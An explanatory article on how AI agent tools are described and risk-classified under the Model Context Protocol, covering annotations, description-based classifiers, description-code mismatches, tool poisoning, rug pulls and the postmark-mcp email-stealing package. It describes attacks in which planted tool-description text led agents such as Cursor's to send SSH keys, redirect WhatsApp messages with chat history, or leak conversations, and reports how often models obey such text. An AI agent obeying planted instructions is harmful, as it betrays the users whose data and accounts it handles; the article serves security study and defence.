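# Misleading Tool Descriptions and the Risk Classification of AI Agent Tools

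## How agent tools are described and sorted by risk

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The model itself can only produce text, so to read a calendar, change a file or send an email it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding program runs for it. Whoever writes a tool also writes a tool description: a name, an explanation in ordinary language, and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. That text is the model's main source of information about the tool.

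Some agent tools are harmless, such as one that searches a folder, while others can do damage, such as one that empties it. An agent may make dozens of calls in one task, and asking a person to approve each one would defeat the purpose of using an agent. So some systems sort tools into risk classes, such as read, write or destructive, and use the class to set how much approval a call needs. They often base the class on the tool's description or on a few yes-or-no hints, both supplied by the tool's author. A careless or dishonest author can therefore influence how closely anyone checks the tool.

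### From the tool list to the call

Agents often get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and the latest version is dated 28 July 2026. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. It may run on the user's own computer or on a stranger's machine across the internet. The client is the AI application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It connects to servers, passes their tool descriptions to the model, and determines which calls need a person's approval.

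A tool definition can be very short. Here is a complete one for an invented tool that deletes files, in the format laid down in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification page on the subject:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "description": "Permanently deletes one file from the project folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": { "type": "string" }
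    },
    "required": ["path"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The `inputSchema` block lists what the model must fill in when it calls the tool, here a single file path. The `annotations` block holds the author's optional hints about the tool's behaviour.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old drafts out of a project folder. The client has already sent the server a `tools/list` request and received its tool definitions, including the one for `delete_file`. The client gives the model these definitions along with the user's request. The model matches the request to a description, picks `delete_file`, and writes a call that includes a path. No file has changed yet, and the client can run the call, refuse it, or ask the user. If the call goes ahead, the client sends the server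 a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the path. The server runs its code, and the result goes back to the model, which reads it before taking the next step.

The model reads a tool's description but never its code. The server sends a definition before the call and a result after it, and the definition has no field for the program that runs in between. If the program behind `delete_file` also copied each file to an outside address before deleting it, the definition above could stay exactly the same, and the model would have no way of knowing. A user who runs the server locally could inspect its files, but a remote server's files aren't on the user's machine.

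A server may also change its list of tools over time. It should then notify any client that has subscribed to such notices, so that the client can fetch the list again. Since the July 2026 revision, the list no longer varies from one connection to the next, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). It may still vary with the caller's authorisation, so two people with different permissions can receive different lists from the same server.

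### The four behavioural hints

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol has let authors attach four yes-or-no annotations to a tool. A March 2026 post on the protocol's official blog explains what each annotation means, what a client should assume if the author omits it, and how a client might use it.

| Hint | Question | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation dialog |
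| `destructiveHint` | Might its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | If yes, warn before running |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call with the same inputs? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside entities, such as websites? | Yes | If yes, treat what comes back as possibly untrusted |

The deletion tool above is classed as destructive but also as safe to repeat, because deleting a file a second time changes nothing further. The delete-user example in Nuxt's *Annotations & input examples*, documentation for a toolkit for building MCP servers, has the same two values for the same reason.

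A tool with no annotations therefore counts as one that modifies things, may destroy them, can't safely run twice and reaches the outside world. Missing hints count as risk because the tool's author may have left them off because the tool is dangerous, or may never have heard of annotations. Treating a safe tool as risky also does less harm than the reverse, since an unnecessary question takes a few seconds of the user's time, while an unapproved deletion can lose the file. The defaults also require an author to make a definite claim to get lighter treatment, which they could otherwise get by writing nothing.

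Many servers ship without annotations, according to the same post, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the pessimistic defaults. A client that applied them strictly would treat a tool that only tells the time as potentially destructive if its author hadn't added the hints. Users who see many prompts about harmless tools have a reason to want fewer of them, which gives client makers a reason to relax the defaults.

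All four hints are unverified claims by the tool's author. The specification says clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, the Model Context Protocol's reference page for its C# software kit, warns developers more bluntly that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. The value of the hints under that rule has been disputed since the first proposal.

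### Approval by risk class

Under tiered approval, the client requires more human involvement for tools in higher risk classes. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old drafts, the agent first calls a search tool to find them. Searching belongs to the read class, so the client runs it without asking, perhaps many times. The agent then calls `delete_file`, which belongs to the destructive class. The client shows a dialog listing what the agent is about to delete and waits for the user to agree before deleting anything. A client might treat creating a new file as an intermediate risk, running the tool without approval but showing a notice.

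This system works only if each tool is in the right class. Putting a search tool in the destructive class adds a click for the user, but a deletion tool in the read class runs without anyone seeing the call. An author who wants to hide what a tool does therefore has every reason to get it into the read class.

MCP leaves the risk tiers to each client. Its specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and that they show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. These are "should" clauses, which are recommendations, while the rule about untrusted annotations is a "must", which is a requirement.

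Confirmation prompts are the most common use of annotations today, according to the Model Context Protocol post. A client might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. This depends on which servers count as trusted, and practice is looser than the specification suggests. As of March 2026, most clients trusted any installed server and drew no further distinctions. If such a client also skipped prompts for read-only tools, the developer of any installed server could choose which of its tools run without confirmation. The specification's "must" about untrusted servers would then apply to almost nothing, since a server that nobody has installed has no tools to call.

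The post draws on discussions with engineers from GitHub, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, so it reflects the views of people who build these products, but it doesn't give a client-by-client count. According to the post, no client let users filter tools by annotation or displayed annotations in the approval prompt, so users couldn't see there what a tool's author had declared. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

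Demand for annotations is also split. Developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which limits the damage an agent can do by running it in an enclosure. Companies that adopt MCP internally want more annotations than exist. Five proposals for new annotations or closely related features were open in March 2026, including hints for secrets and unsafe output.

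### Classifiers that read the description

When the hints are missing or untrusted, a system can try to infer a tool's risk class with a description-based classifier, which is a rule, a trained model or a language model that uses only the tool's description. Three research systems from 2026 contain one, and they use the resulting label for quite different purposes.

The label can decide whether the agent gets to see a tool at all. When a library holds thousands of tools, a search step usually picks a handful to show the agent, and it normally picks by relevance to the task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, added risk to that choice. They gave each tool's name and description to three AI systems (Claude Code, Codex and Qwen) and asked for a single number from 1 to 5:

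- Level 1 is for read-only tools that have no side effects and touch nothing sensitive.
- Level 2 is for small, reversible actions, or access to personal data of a non-sensitive kind.
- Level 3 is for sensitive data or lasting changes.
- Level 4 is for irreversible actions, security controls and system-level permissions.
- Level 5 is for large-scale harm, intrusion into systems or severe loss of privacy.

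If the three answers matched, the label stood. If they spanned one level, the researchers took the median, and they reviewed anything wider themselves. In this way they labelled 6,108 tools and used the labels to train a small network that predicts risk from a numerical encoding of the tool. The system then ranks tools by

s(q, t) = f_rel(q, t) − λ · f_risk(t)

where q is the user's request, t is the tool, f_rel is the tool's relevance to the request, f_risk is its predicted risk, and λ sets how heavily risk weighs. Both scores run from 0 to 1. In the main tests λ was 0.1, and the training scale puts level 1 at 0 and level 5 at 1. If the network reproduced its labels perfectly, a tool that slipped from level 4 to level 1 would gain 0.075 in the ranking. That is a modest push, and it matters most when several tools fit the request about equally well.

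On UltraTool, a benchmark of 2,032 tools, a ranking trained on relevance alone filled 18.8% of the top five places with tools at level 3 or above. Adding the risk score reduced this to 13.8%. The full system, with an optional filter meant to allow only one such tool per list, reduced it to 7.3%. However, the filter can also exclude risky tools that some requests need. Among those requests, the share with at least one suitable risky tool in the top five fell from 66.0% to 39.7%.

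A human expert who hadn't seen the labels rated 150 of the tools, choosing the same risk level for 60.0% of them and a level within one step for 77.3%. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.362, which is low for labels meant to guide safety decisions. Most of the wide disagreements involved descriptions that were unclear about access to personal, financial or health data, and in those cases the expert chose the more cautious level. The labelling process had tended to treat a tool as safe when its description didn't mention a risk, whereas MCP's rule is to assume a tool is risky when hints are missing.

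SEAGENT, a security framework that Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, puts its labels to work later, at the moment of the call. A language model receives a structured description of the tool, covering its function, inputs and outputs, and returns five labels:

- what the tool acts on (local, external or physical);
- the kind of action (read, write or execute);
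- the sensitivity of the operation (low, moderate or high);
- whether the output is general or personal;
- whether the output is trusted or unfiltered.

Written policies then allow a call, deny it, or refer it to the user, and a call that matches no policy goes through. The policies also take into account where information came from during the task. To stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, one policy blocks any write or execute tool of moderate or high sensitivity once unfiltered external text has flowed towards it.

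Agreement with people was much better here, with an overall kappa of 0.9456 between OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators on 80 benchmark tools. Agreement was lowest for sensitivity, at 0.7670, which is the attribute the policies rely on most. Three of the four policies in the evaluation can block a tool only if its sensitivity is above low. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, so none of those three policies could have blocked it. The human annotators had rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. Ji and colleagues therefore have people check and correct the model's labels, though they would prefer that developers with inside knowledge do the labelling.

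*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses the coarsest labels of the three. Its system, built largely at the AI company Perplexity, uses a language model to label each tool Read, Write or Execute based on the tool's name, description and parameters. Read tools retrieve information, Write tools change stored data, and Execute tools start an interaction with an outside party. The system counts the write and execute calls in each run and, for each type of task, sets a limit that 95% of past attack-free runs stayed within. If a call would take a new run over the limit, a monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider whether the user's request requires it. The limit then rises by half, and the agent may propose the call again. No person was involved in the tests, though Du and colleagues expect a deployed version to involve the user.

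A destructive tool labelled Read would not add to this count, but it would still count towards separate limits on total calls and on the amount of text the model processes. The system also has controls that don't use the label, such as a list of permitted tools and restrictions taken from the user's request. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, these controls alone cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 5.9%, and adding all the running limits cut it to 1.4%. A wrong label would therefore do less damage in this system than in SEAGENT, where it can switch off a policy outright.

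None of these agreement figures or attack rates measures what happens when a tool's author tries to fool the classifier. The human comparisons used benchmark tools, whose authors had no motive to disguise them. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted software kit, and Du and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. The RATION team also ran attacks that went beyond their own assumption, with an attacker who could revise the planted text after each failure. In the telecom tasks where they tried this, every successful attack used an altered tool description to mislead the agent, not the labelling model.

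## False, understated, vague and instruction-bearing descriptions

Even a classifier that reads every description perfectly will put some tools in too low a risk class, because the description itself can be at fault. It can go wrong in four ways:

- A false description states a different function from the one the code performs. The author calls the tool a file search, for example, but the code deletes files.
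- An understated description is true as far as it goes but omits effects that would raise the risk class. The tool does search files, but it also uploads each search term to an outside server.
- A vague description is too general to settle what the tool does. "Process local files" would fit a search or a deletion.
- A poisoned description contains text meant to steer the agent that reads it, such as an order to open a private file first.

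A reader can spot vague wording and planted instructions in the description itself, but has to compare it with the code to tell whether it is false or understated. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of description quality, has separate standards for accuracy, meaning agreement with the code, and clarity, meaning freedom from vague or ambiguous wording. For example, "Process local files" is accurate but unclear if the tool searches files, while "Search local files by name" is clear but inaccurate if the tool deletes them.

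### What counts as a mismatch

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, give a formal definition of a description-code mismatch. They treat a tool T as a pair (D, C), where D is the tool description and C is the code. A mismatch, which they abbreviate as DCI, is then

DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

Φ_claim is the function stated or implied in the description, and Φ_act is the function that the code performs. Ψ_claim is the set of effects on the tool's surroundings that the description discloses, and Ψ_act is the set that the code produces when it runs. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ⊈ means "is not wholly contained in". A description therefore mismatches the code if the claimed and actual functions differ, or if the code has at least one effect that the description doesn't disclose.

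The functions in a tool's description must match its actual functions exactly, so claiming too much or too little counts as a mismatch. For effects, the description must include every effect the tool has, but it can also list effects that never occur. A search tool still passes the test for effects if its description warns that it may write temporary files and it never does.

Shi and colleagues divide functional mismatches into four subtypes, according to how the claimed and actual functions overlap. Functionality is undeclared if the code does everything claimed and more, overclaimed if it does only part of what is claimed, and misclaimed if the two have nothing in common. It is ambiguous if the description doesn't identify a single function. Three more subtypes cover effects the description omits: resource use above some threshold, lasting changes to the system, and sensitive data sent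 externally.

The researchers illustrate all seven with variations on one tool, "search local files by name". They don't assign risk classes, so the last two columns below add them. "Local" means the tool stays on the user's machine, and "external" means it deals with outside systems.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does | Class from the text | Class the code deserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
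| Undeclared functionality | Search local files by name | Searches local files and cloud storage | Read, local | Read, external |
| Overclaimed functionality | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches local files only | Read, external | Read, local |
| Misclaimed functionality | Search local files by name | Deletes the file | Read, local | Destructive, local |
| Ambiguous functionality | Process local files | Searches local files by name | Anything from read to destructive, local | Read, local |
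| Resource overconsumption | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk, then searches | Read, local | Write, local, if it saves the index |
| State mutation | Search local files by name | Opens the folder to every account on the machine, then searches | Read, local | Destructive, local |
| Data leakage | Search local files by name | Searches, then uploads the search term | Read, local | Read, external |

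The state-mutation tool counts as destructive here because its code replaces the folder's old access settings, and MCP distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones. The tool would move from level 1 to level 4 on the five-level scale that Li, Yu and colleagues used to rank tools. Level 4 covers security controls and system-level permissions.

Functions and effects can overlap. Searching cloud storage is an undeclared function in this scheme, but it also sends the file name to a cloud service, which is an effect. Shi and colleagues accept that subtypes can occur together, and they count each case under its primary subtype.

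How a vague description is classed depends on the classifier. A cautious classifier would assume that "process local files" might include deleting them, and would ask the user more often than necessary. A lenient one would choose the read class because the description mentions no danger. That is right for the code in the table but would be wrong if the code deleted files. Vagueness alone is weak evidence of danger. Shi and colleagues found a real tool described as "Process some data" whose code only put two inputs into a fixed sentence.

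### When a mismatch lowers the class

Overclaiming is the only one of the seven subtypes whose example ends up in too high a risk class. The tool's author claims more reach than the code has, so at worst the client asks an unnecessary question. Overclaiming was also the most common subtype in the servers that Shi and colleagues checked, at 35.4% of mismatches, so the number of mismatched tools can be much larger than the number in too low a class. An earlier study of mismatches, *Don’t believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), set aside as ignorable for security any features that tool authors claimed but never implemented.

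For approval decisions, a narrower condition is more useful. Let R be the rule that turns a set of effects into a risk class, and let Ψ_claim include the effects that a reader would infer from the stated function as well as those the author spells out. The description lowers the tool's class when

R(Ψ_claim) < R(Ψ_act)

A description lowers a tool's class when the declared effects imply a lower class than the actual effects deserve. Under any sensible R, adding an effect never lowers the class, so if the description declares every actual effect, the actual class can't be higher than the declared one. A lowered class therefore always involves an omitted effect, which counts as a mismatch under the second half of Shi and colleagues' definition.

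An omitted effect matters for approval only if it would put the tool in a higher class than the declared effects do. If an author describes a tool as deleting old files and doesn't mention that it also writes a line to a log, the description is a mismatch, but the tool is already in the destructive class. Unmentioned writes, deletions and uploads often do raise the class when the declared function is a search or a lookup.

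Overclaiming can lower the class when the author claims a safeguard or a limit instead of an extra feature. Shi and colleagues found three real examples:

- A tool for submitting orders to a currency exchange came with a promise that the user would have to approve each order. The code submitted orders directly.
- A database tool offered to run queries "safely", but the code ran any command it received, without checks, and saved the changes.
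- A tool for converting a "local PDF file" to text uploaded the file to an outside service.

In each case, a reader who believes the claim will rule out an effect. These examples fit the condition if Ψ_claim contains only the effects the reader still expects given the claimed safeguard.

A tool description that promises confirmation can be true in one client and false in another, because an MCP server can ask the user a question only if the client can relay it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, searched the code of 1,000 server repositories and found 168 tools that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the client can't relay the question, 130 of these tools can still run, either without confirmation or by accepting a confirmation flag that the model can set itself.

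The condition also requires some way of ranking classes, and it isn't obvious whether deleting a file is worse than leaking one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) avoids that comparison. It concerns agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads, and it ranks access to each of eight resources separately as none, read, write or admin. The resources include files, the network and databases. A declaration is too low if the code exceeds it on any resource. A local search that secretly uploads its search term stays at "read" for files but rises from "none" to "write" for the network. However, creating a file and deleting one are both "write" on this scale, so a deletion tool described as creating files would pass.

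Omitting an effect from a tool's description can lower the tool's risk class only if the classification scheme accounts for that effect. For example, a developer could honestly mark a search tool that uploads data as read-only, since it needn't change anything on the user's machine, and disclose the upload through `openWorldHint`. A client that checks only `readOnlyHint` would run the tool without asking the user, and a more truthful description wouldn't change that.

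### Why poisoned descriptions are different

A poisoned tool description can cause an agent to do harm even when the tool's code is harmless. The security company Invariant Labs introduced the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) for hiding malicious instructions in tool descriptions, where they are visible to AI models but not to users. The notification's first example is a tool that adds two numbers. Its code only returns the sum, but its description includes instructions for the agent to read private files and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. The agent does this with access it already has, and whoever runs the server receives the files.

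This tool's code performs its stated function and has no hidden effects. Someone who compared that function with the code could correctly put the tool in the read class. The condition for a lowered class isn't met, but the tool is still dangerous to connect.

An instruction-bearing description can affect an agent that never calls the tool. The agent reads the descriptions of all connected tools before choosing one, so instructions in one description can change how it uses another tool. In Invariant Labs' second example, the agent sent emails through a trusted server, and the description of a number-adding tool on a different server made it redirect them. Approval prompts for the adding tool would not have helped, because the agent didn't need to call it. By contrast, the hidden deletion in a falsely described search tool happens only when the tool runs, so the client has a chance to stop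 it.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also separates attacks through a tool's description from attacks through its code. Besides planted instructions, its description category includes exaggerating a tool's usefulness so that the agent picks it more often, and asking for more information than the job requires. For example, a restaurant-booking tool might request health data on the pretext of checking for allergies. Exaggeration rarely lowers a tool's risk class, but it could lead agents to make more calls to a tool whose class is already too low.

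A scanner that reads tool descriptions is also more likely to catch a poisoned description than an understated one. To steer an agent, a poisoned description has to contain something for the agent to act on, such as a command or a reference to another tool, and the scanner may spot it. An understated description contains nothing suspicious. For example, "Search local files by name" reads the same whether or not the code uploads the search term.

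A tool doesn't stand out by having a description that omits risks, either. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tool descriptions. Only 325 of the tools had any annotations, and only 7% of the descriptions gave explicit security guidance, so a scanner that flagged every description without such guidance would flag nearly all of them.

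A tool's description can contain planted instructions and omit an upload that the code performs. If a language model assigns the tool's risk class, the instructions might also lead it to assign a lower one.

### Hard cases

Li, Ma and colleagues give the example of a tool that looks up a user's profile in a database. Its code fetches the name and email address, as described, and then updates the record's last-access time. They compare it with a variant that has the same description but whose code deletes the record.

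Read literally, MCP's rules make neither tool read-only, because even updating a timestamp changes the tool's environment. The update also overwrites the old timestamp, so a strict reader could classify the harmless version as destructive too. Both versions would then be in the same class, even though only one deletes anything more than a timestamp.

The web has a similar problem with GET, the request a browser sends to fetch a page. The HTTP/1.0 standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *12.2 Safe Methods*, reserves GET for retrieval but says that a server may still produce side effects. Users aren't accountable for those effects, according to the standard, because they didn't request them. This rule is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it is little help in deciding when to ask permission, because it treats the hidden deletion the same as the timestamp.

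A better test is whether the change could matter to anyone. A new last-access time usually doesn't. But if a company deletes accounts that nobody has opened for a year, an agent's lookups would keep dormant accounts from being deleted. Shi and colleagues' definition has a threshold for resource use but none for changes of state, so it counts the timestamp change as a mismatch in every case. A risk scheme can be more lenient, for instance by putting small, reversible changes in a low-risk class.

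Shi and colleagues open with a weather tool that also saves each city the user asks about, updates the user's profile, and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may only have wanted to improve recommendations. The saved history makes this a write tool, so a description that omits it lowers the tool's apparent risk class. Omitting the analytics report is also a mismatch, but it leaves the external mark unchanged, even though the report may be what a user would most want to know about. A weather tool normally has to contact an outside service to get a forecast, so a reader would already have marked it as external, and a yes-or-no hint can't show that a second recipient now gets the data.

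The danger of some tools depends on their inputs. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to extend MCP, gives the example of a `manage_files` tool that can read or delete files. An honest author has to mark it destructive because fixed hints describe the worst case, and users then get warnings about harmless reads. Yao and colleagues use the same rule, counting a tool as destructive if some call to it could do irreversible damage, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. On this reading, Ψ_act contains the effects of every possible call, and an author who marks `manage_files` read-only because most calls are reads has understated its effects.

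Under the proposal, a client could send the server the inputs it intends to use and get back hints for that call. This would reduce unnecessary warnings, but the hints would still come from the server's author. The proposal reached draft status in February 2026, and the Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations lists hints that change between calls as an open question.

Risk can also depend on the other tools in a session, as Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post points out. A tool that searches emails becomes more dangerous if the agent can also read untrusted web pages and send messages. Even an accurate description of the search tool can't show a client which other tools are connected.

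Even careful readers of a tool's source code don't always agree on its risk class. In Yao and colleagues' study, two AI models read the source code of tools and labelled each tool as destructive or not, and they agreed on 89%. Two human annotators then checked a sample. Of the 56 tools they were sure about, they agreed with the AI label on 51. The AI label for the other five was "destructive", but the humans judged the action reversible or harmless. Whether a description has lowered a tool's class is therefore a matter of judgement in borderline cases, though not in clear ones such as the search tool that deletes files.

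### Deceit and stale documentation

Shi and colleagues deliberately left the developer's intent out of their formal definition, because mismatches also arise in ordinary development. A programmer might publish a search tool with an accurate description, add a usage log six months later, and forget to update the description. MCP's Python software development kit can also automatically use the comment at the top of a function as the tool's description, so an agent relies on a note written for other programmers. Among servers with several mismatched tools, about two-thirds of the mismatches were of the server's most common subtype. The researchers suggest that shared templates and documentation habits may explain this.

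Agent skills provide further evidence that understatement doesn't require malicious intent. A skill's author can list tools that the agent may use without asking. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills and found that 770 had such a list, and that 59% of those lists understated what the skill could do. About one in twenty of the 6,309 skills showed signs of malicious intent. The list grants permission and isn't meant as a full inventory, so an author who leaves something off hasn't necessarily lied.

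Pandey and colleagues attribute the pattern to a lack of enforcement. On phones, an app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, and developers tend to request too many. A skill can use tools that its author never listed, so the author loses nothing by leaving some out. MCP's unverified descriptions and hints share this weakness.

A classifier that sees only the description will assign the same class whether the author lied or forgot. If the code deletes files and the description doesn't say so, the client will skip the confirmation prompt and the user will lose the files in either case. A single mismatch often doesn't reveal the motive. The developer of the exchange tool with the missing approval step may never have got round to writing that step, or may have hoped to get orders through without approval.

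An author's intent affects which errors occur and how the author responds when someone finds them. Careless authors both overstate and understate what their tools do, and many of their mistakes, such as advertising a feature that doesn't exist, leave the risk class unchanged or too high. A dishonest author can choose an omission that lowers the class and use it only on the most harmful tool. A careless author who learns of a mismatch will probably correct the description, but a dishonest one may look for wording that passes the next check.

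## Reported incidents with Model Context Protocol servers

Most of the well-known attacks through MCP servers are demonstrations by security researchers. The best-documented theft from real users came in September 2025, when an email package called `postmark-mcp` secretly copied messages to an outside address. The table compares it with two demonstrations from April 2025.

| Case | Stated function | Class that function suggests | Where the deceit lay | Who was harmed |
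|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, 1 April 2025 | Adds two numbers | Read | Instructions planted in the description | Nobody (demonstration) |
| Trivia tool, 7 April 2025 | Returns a fact of the day | Read | Instructions added to the description after approval | Nobody (demonstration) |
| `postmark-mcp`, September 2025 | Sends an email | Destructive, external | One line of code, added in an update | Users of the package, number unknown |

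None of these attacks depended on a tool being assigned too low a risk class. The tools had no annotations, so a client that applied MCP's defaults would have treated all three as potentially destructive. In both demonstrations, the attack worked even though the client asked for approval.

### Demonstrations against Cursor

Invariant Labs tested its poisoned calculator on Cursor, an AI coding assistant. Cursor's agent followed the planted instructions and sent the server the user's SSH keys, which can give access to other computers, and a type of configuration file that often holds credentials for other MCP servers.

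Before the call, Cursor showed a confirmation dialog that summarised the tool's name and hid most of the input. Even the extended view left out the stolen key. The user also could not see the planted instructions, because Cursor listed the tool without its description, according to Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote Invariant Labs' notification. Classifying the tool as riskier would only have triggered the confirmation dialog that Cursor already showed.

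The second demonstration, in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), used a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and a malicious server with a trivia tool. The trivia tool had a harmless description when the user approved it. The second time the malicious server started, it supplied a new description, which made the agent redirect outgoing WhatsApp messages to the attacker and attach the user's chat history. The agent never had to call the trivia tool. The data left through the genuine WhatsApp server, so running the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't have stopped the leak.

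Cursor asked for approval here too, correctly treating the WhatsApp message as a high-risk action. But the dialog showed a phone number that few users would check and what looked like a short greeting, while the chat history was in the part of the text that wasn't visible.

Two days later the researchers added a version that needed no malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This attack was slightly harder to get working. The researchers suggest that models may give less authority to a tool's output than to its description.

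Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes another demonstration from the same month. A planted tool description made the model wait until the user typed a common phrase, then send the attacker the whole conversation up to that point. An attacker could also choose a trigger that appears only in valuable conversations, such as the format of a password or key.

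### Rug pulls

The trivia tool is an example of a rug pull, in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs used the term for changes to a tool's description, but an attacker can also change the code without changing the description.

Clients do little to prevent either kind. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) examined Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. These clients fetch tool descriptions again at times such as a restart and accept the new text without checking it. Some clients show a tool's description when the user first installs the tool, but Invariant Labs found that they don't notify the user of later changes to the description.

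A server's code can also change without the user noticing. Many MCP servers come from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and a common way of launching them downloads the newest version each time. The user may therefore approve one version and later run another.

A rug pull can leave a tool with an outdated risk class. Suppose a client puts a file-search tool in the read class, and the tool is then updated to delete files. If the author also updates the description, the client can correct the class by running its classifier again. If the author changes only the code, the classifier receives the same text and will normally give the same answer. Pinning the definition at approval has the same limit, since it detects only changes to the text.

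Someone other than the tool's original author can also make the change. Many registries, which are public directories of MCP servers, only link to code on GitHub. In mid-2025 Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 pointed to names that developers had given up when they renamed their accounts. Anyone who claimed one of these names could put a different server at the address in the registry. Li and Gao also found five working GitHub access tokens in public configuration examples, which would have let a stranger edit the owners' servers directly. They didn't report that anyone had exploited these weaknesses.

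### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 someone copied the code of the MCP server made by Postmark, an email delivery service, and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The security company Koi discovered that version 1.0.16 had added a single line of code that sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to the publisher's own server. Postmark confirmed that it was not involved with the package and had not yet published its own server on npm. The public record of the malware, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also traces the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16.

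The package's tool descriptions contained no false statements, but the one for `sendEmail` was understated because it omitted the blind copy. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* includes the full code of version 1.0.18. The `sendEmail` tool had no explanatory text, only its name and short notes on inputs such as the recipient and the subject. The blind copy went to an address fixed in the code, so it didn't appear among the inputs. A second tool, which sent emails from a template, didn't have the line that added the blind copy.

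Snyk found no other notable difference between this version and 1.0.15, the last harmless one. An agent would therefore have read the same text before and after the theft began, and nothing in that text would have changed a description-based classifier's answer.

The tool should have been in a high risk class from the start, because its name makes clear that it sends email, which Yao and colleagues count as a destructive action. The secret copy is a description-code mismatch and would count as data leakage under Shi and colleagues' scheme. But it doesn't lower the tool's class, because sending email already means passing data to an outside party. If a client had asked the user to approve each message, it could have shown the correct recipient, subject and text, and the user would have had no reason to refuse.

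The amount of stolen email is uncertain. Koi suggested that about 300 organisations might have been sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi presents this as guesswork, and downloads are a poor measure of users because one user can download a package many times.

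The package also had little time to spread. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious one to 17 September. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643. By these dates, all 15 harmless versions came out within about two days, although Koi describes a tool that developers had come to rely on over those versions.

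Koi, Snyk and Postmark do not name any victims. Anyone who sent an email with the malicious `sendEmail` tool disclosed its contents to a stranger, which could include password resets and invoices. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but installed copies would continue to forward email until users removed them.

Postmark's genuine server now has risk annotations on all 24 of its tools. In a post about the server's first year, Postmark explains that clients can use them to ask the user before deleting anything or sending a real email. The annotations make an honest server safer, but they wouldn't expose an impostor. Someone who copied the server and added a hidden recipient to its emails could keep the annotations, and they would still give each tool the right risk class.

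At least one more malicious package has appeared since. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* reports malicious code in every version of `mcp-server-postgres`, an npm package whose name suggests a connector for the Postgres database. The listing concerns the package's code and doesn't establish that its tool descriptions were misleading or that anyone lost data.

### How often agents obey planted text

Several research teams have measured how often agents follow instructions planted in tool descriptions. Those measurements don't show how often a classifier puts a tool in the wrong class. For example, `postmark-mcp` had no planted instructions, so an agent that ignored all such instructions would still have leaked email through it.

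The best-known early measurement comes from *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025), which built 1,348 test cases around 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers. Each case combined an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool, whose description contained a planted instruction. The model saw this description alongside those of the genuine tools. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the planted instruction.

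Attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid responses across 20 model settings. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed an input in a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Models rarely refused, and even the one that refused most often, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in fewer than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text, but in 18.9% of failures it had called the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues didn't count these calls as successes, so their rates understate how often the text influenced the model.

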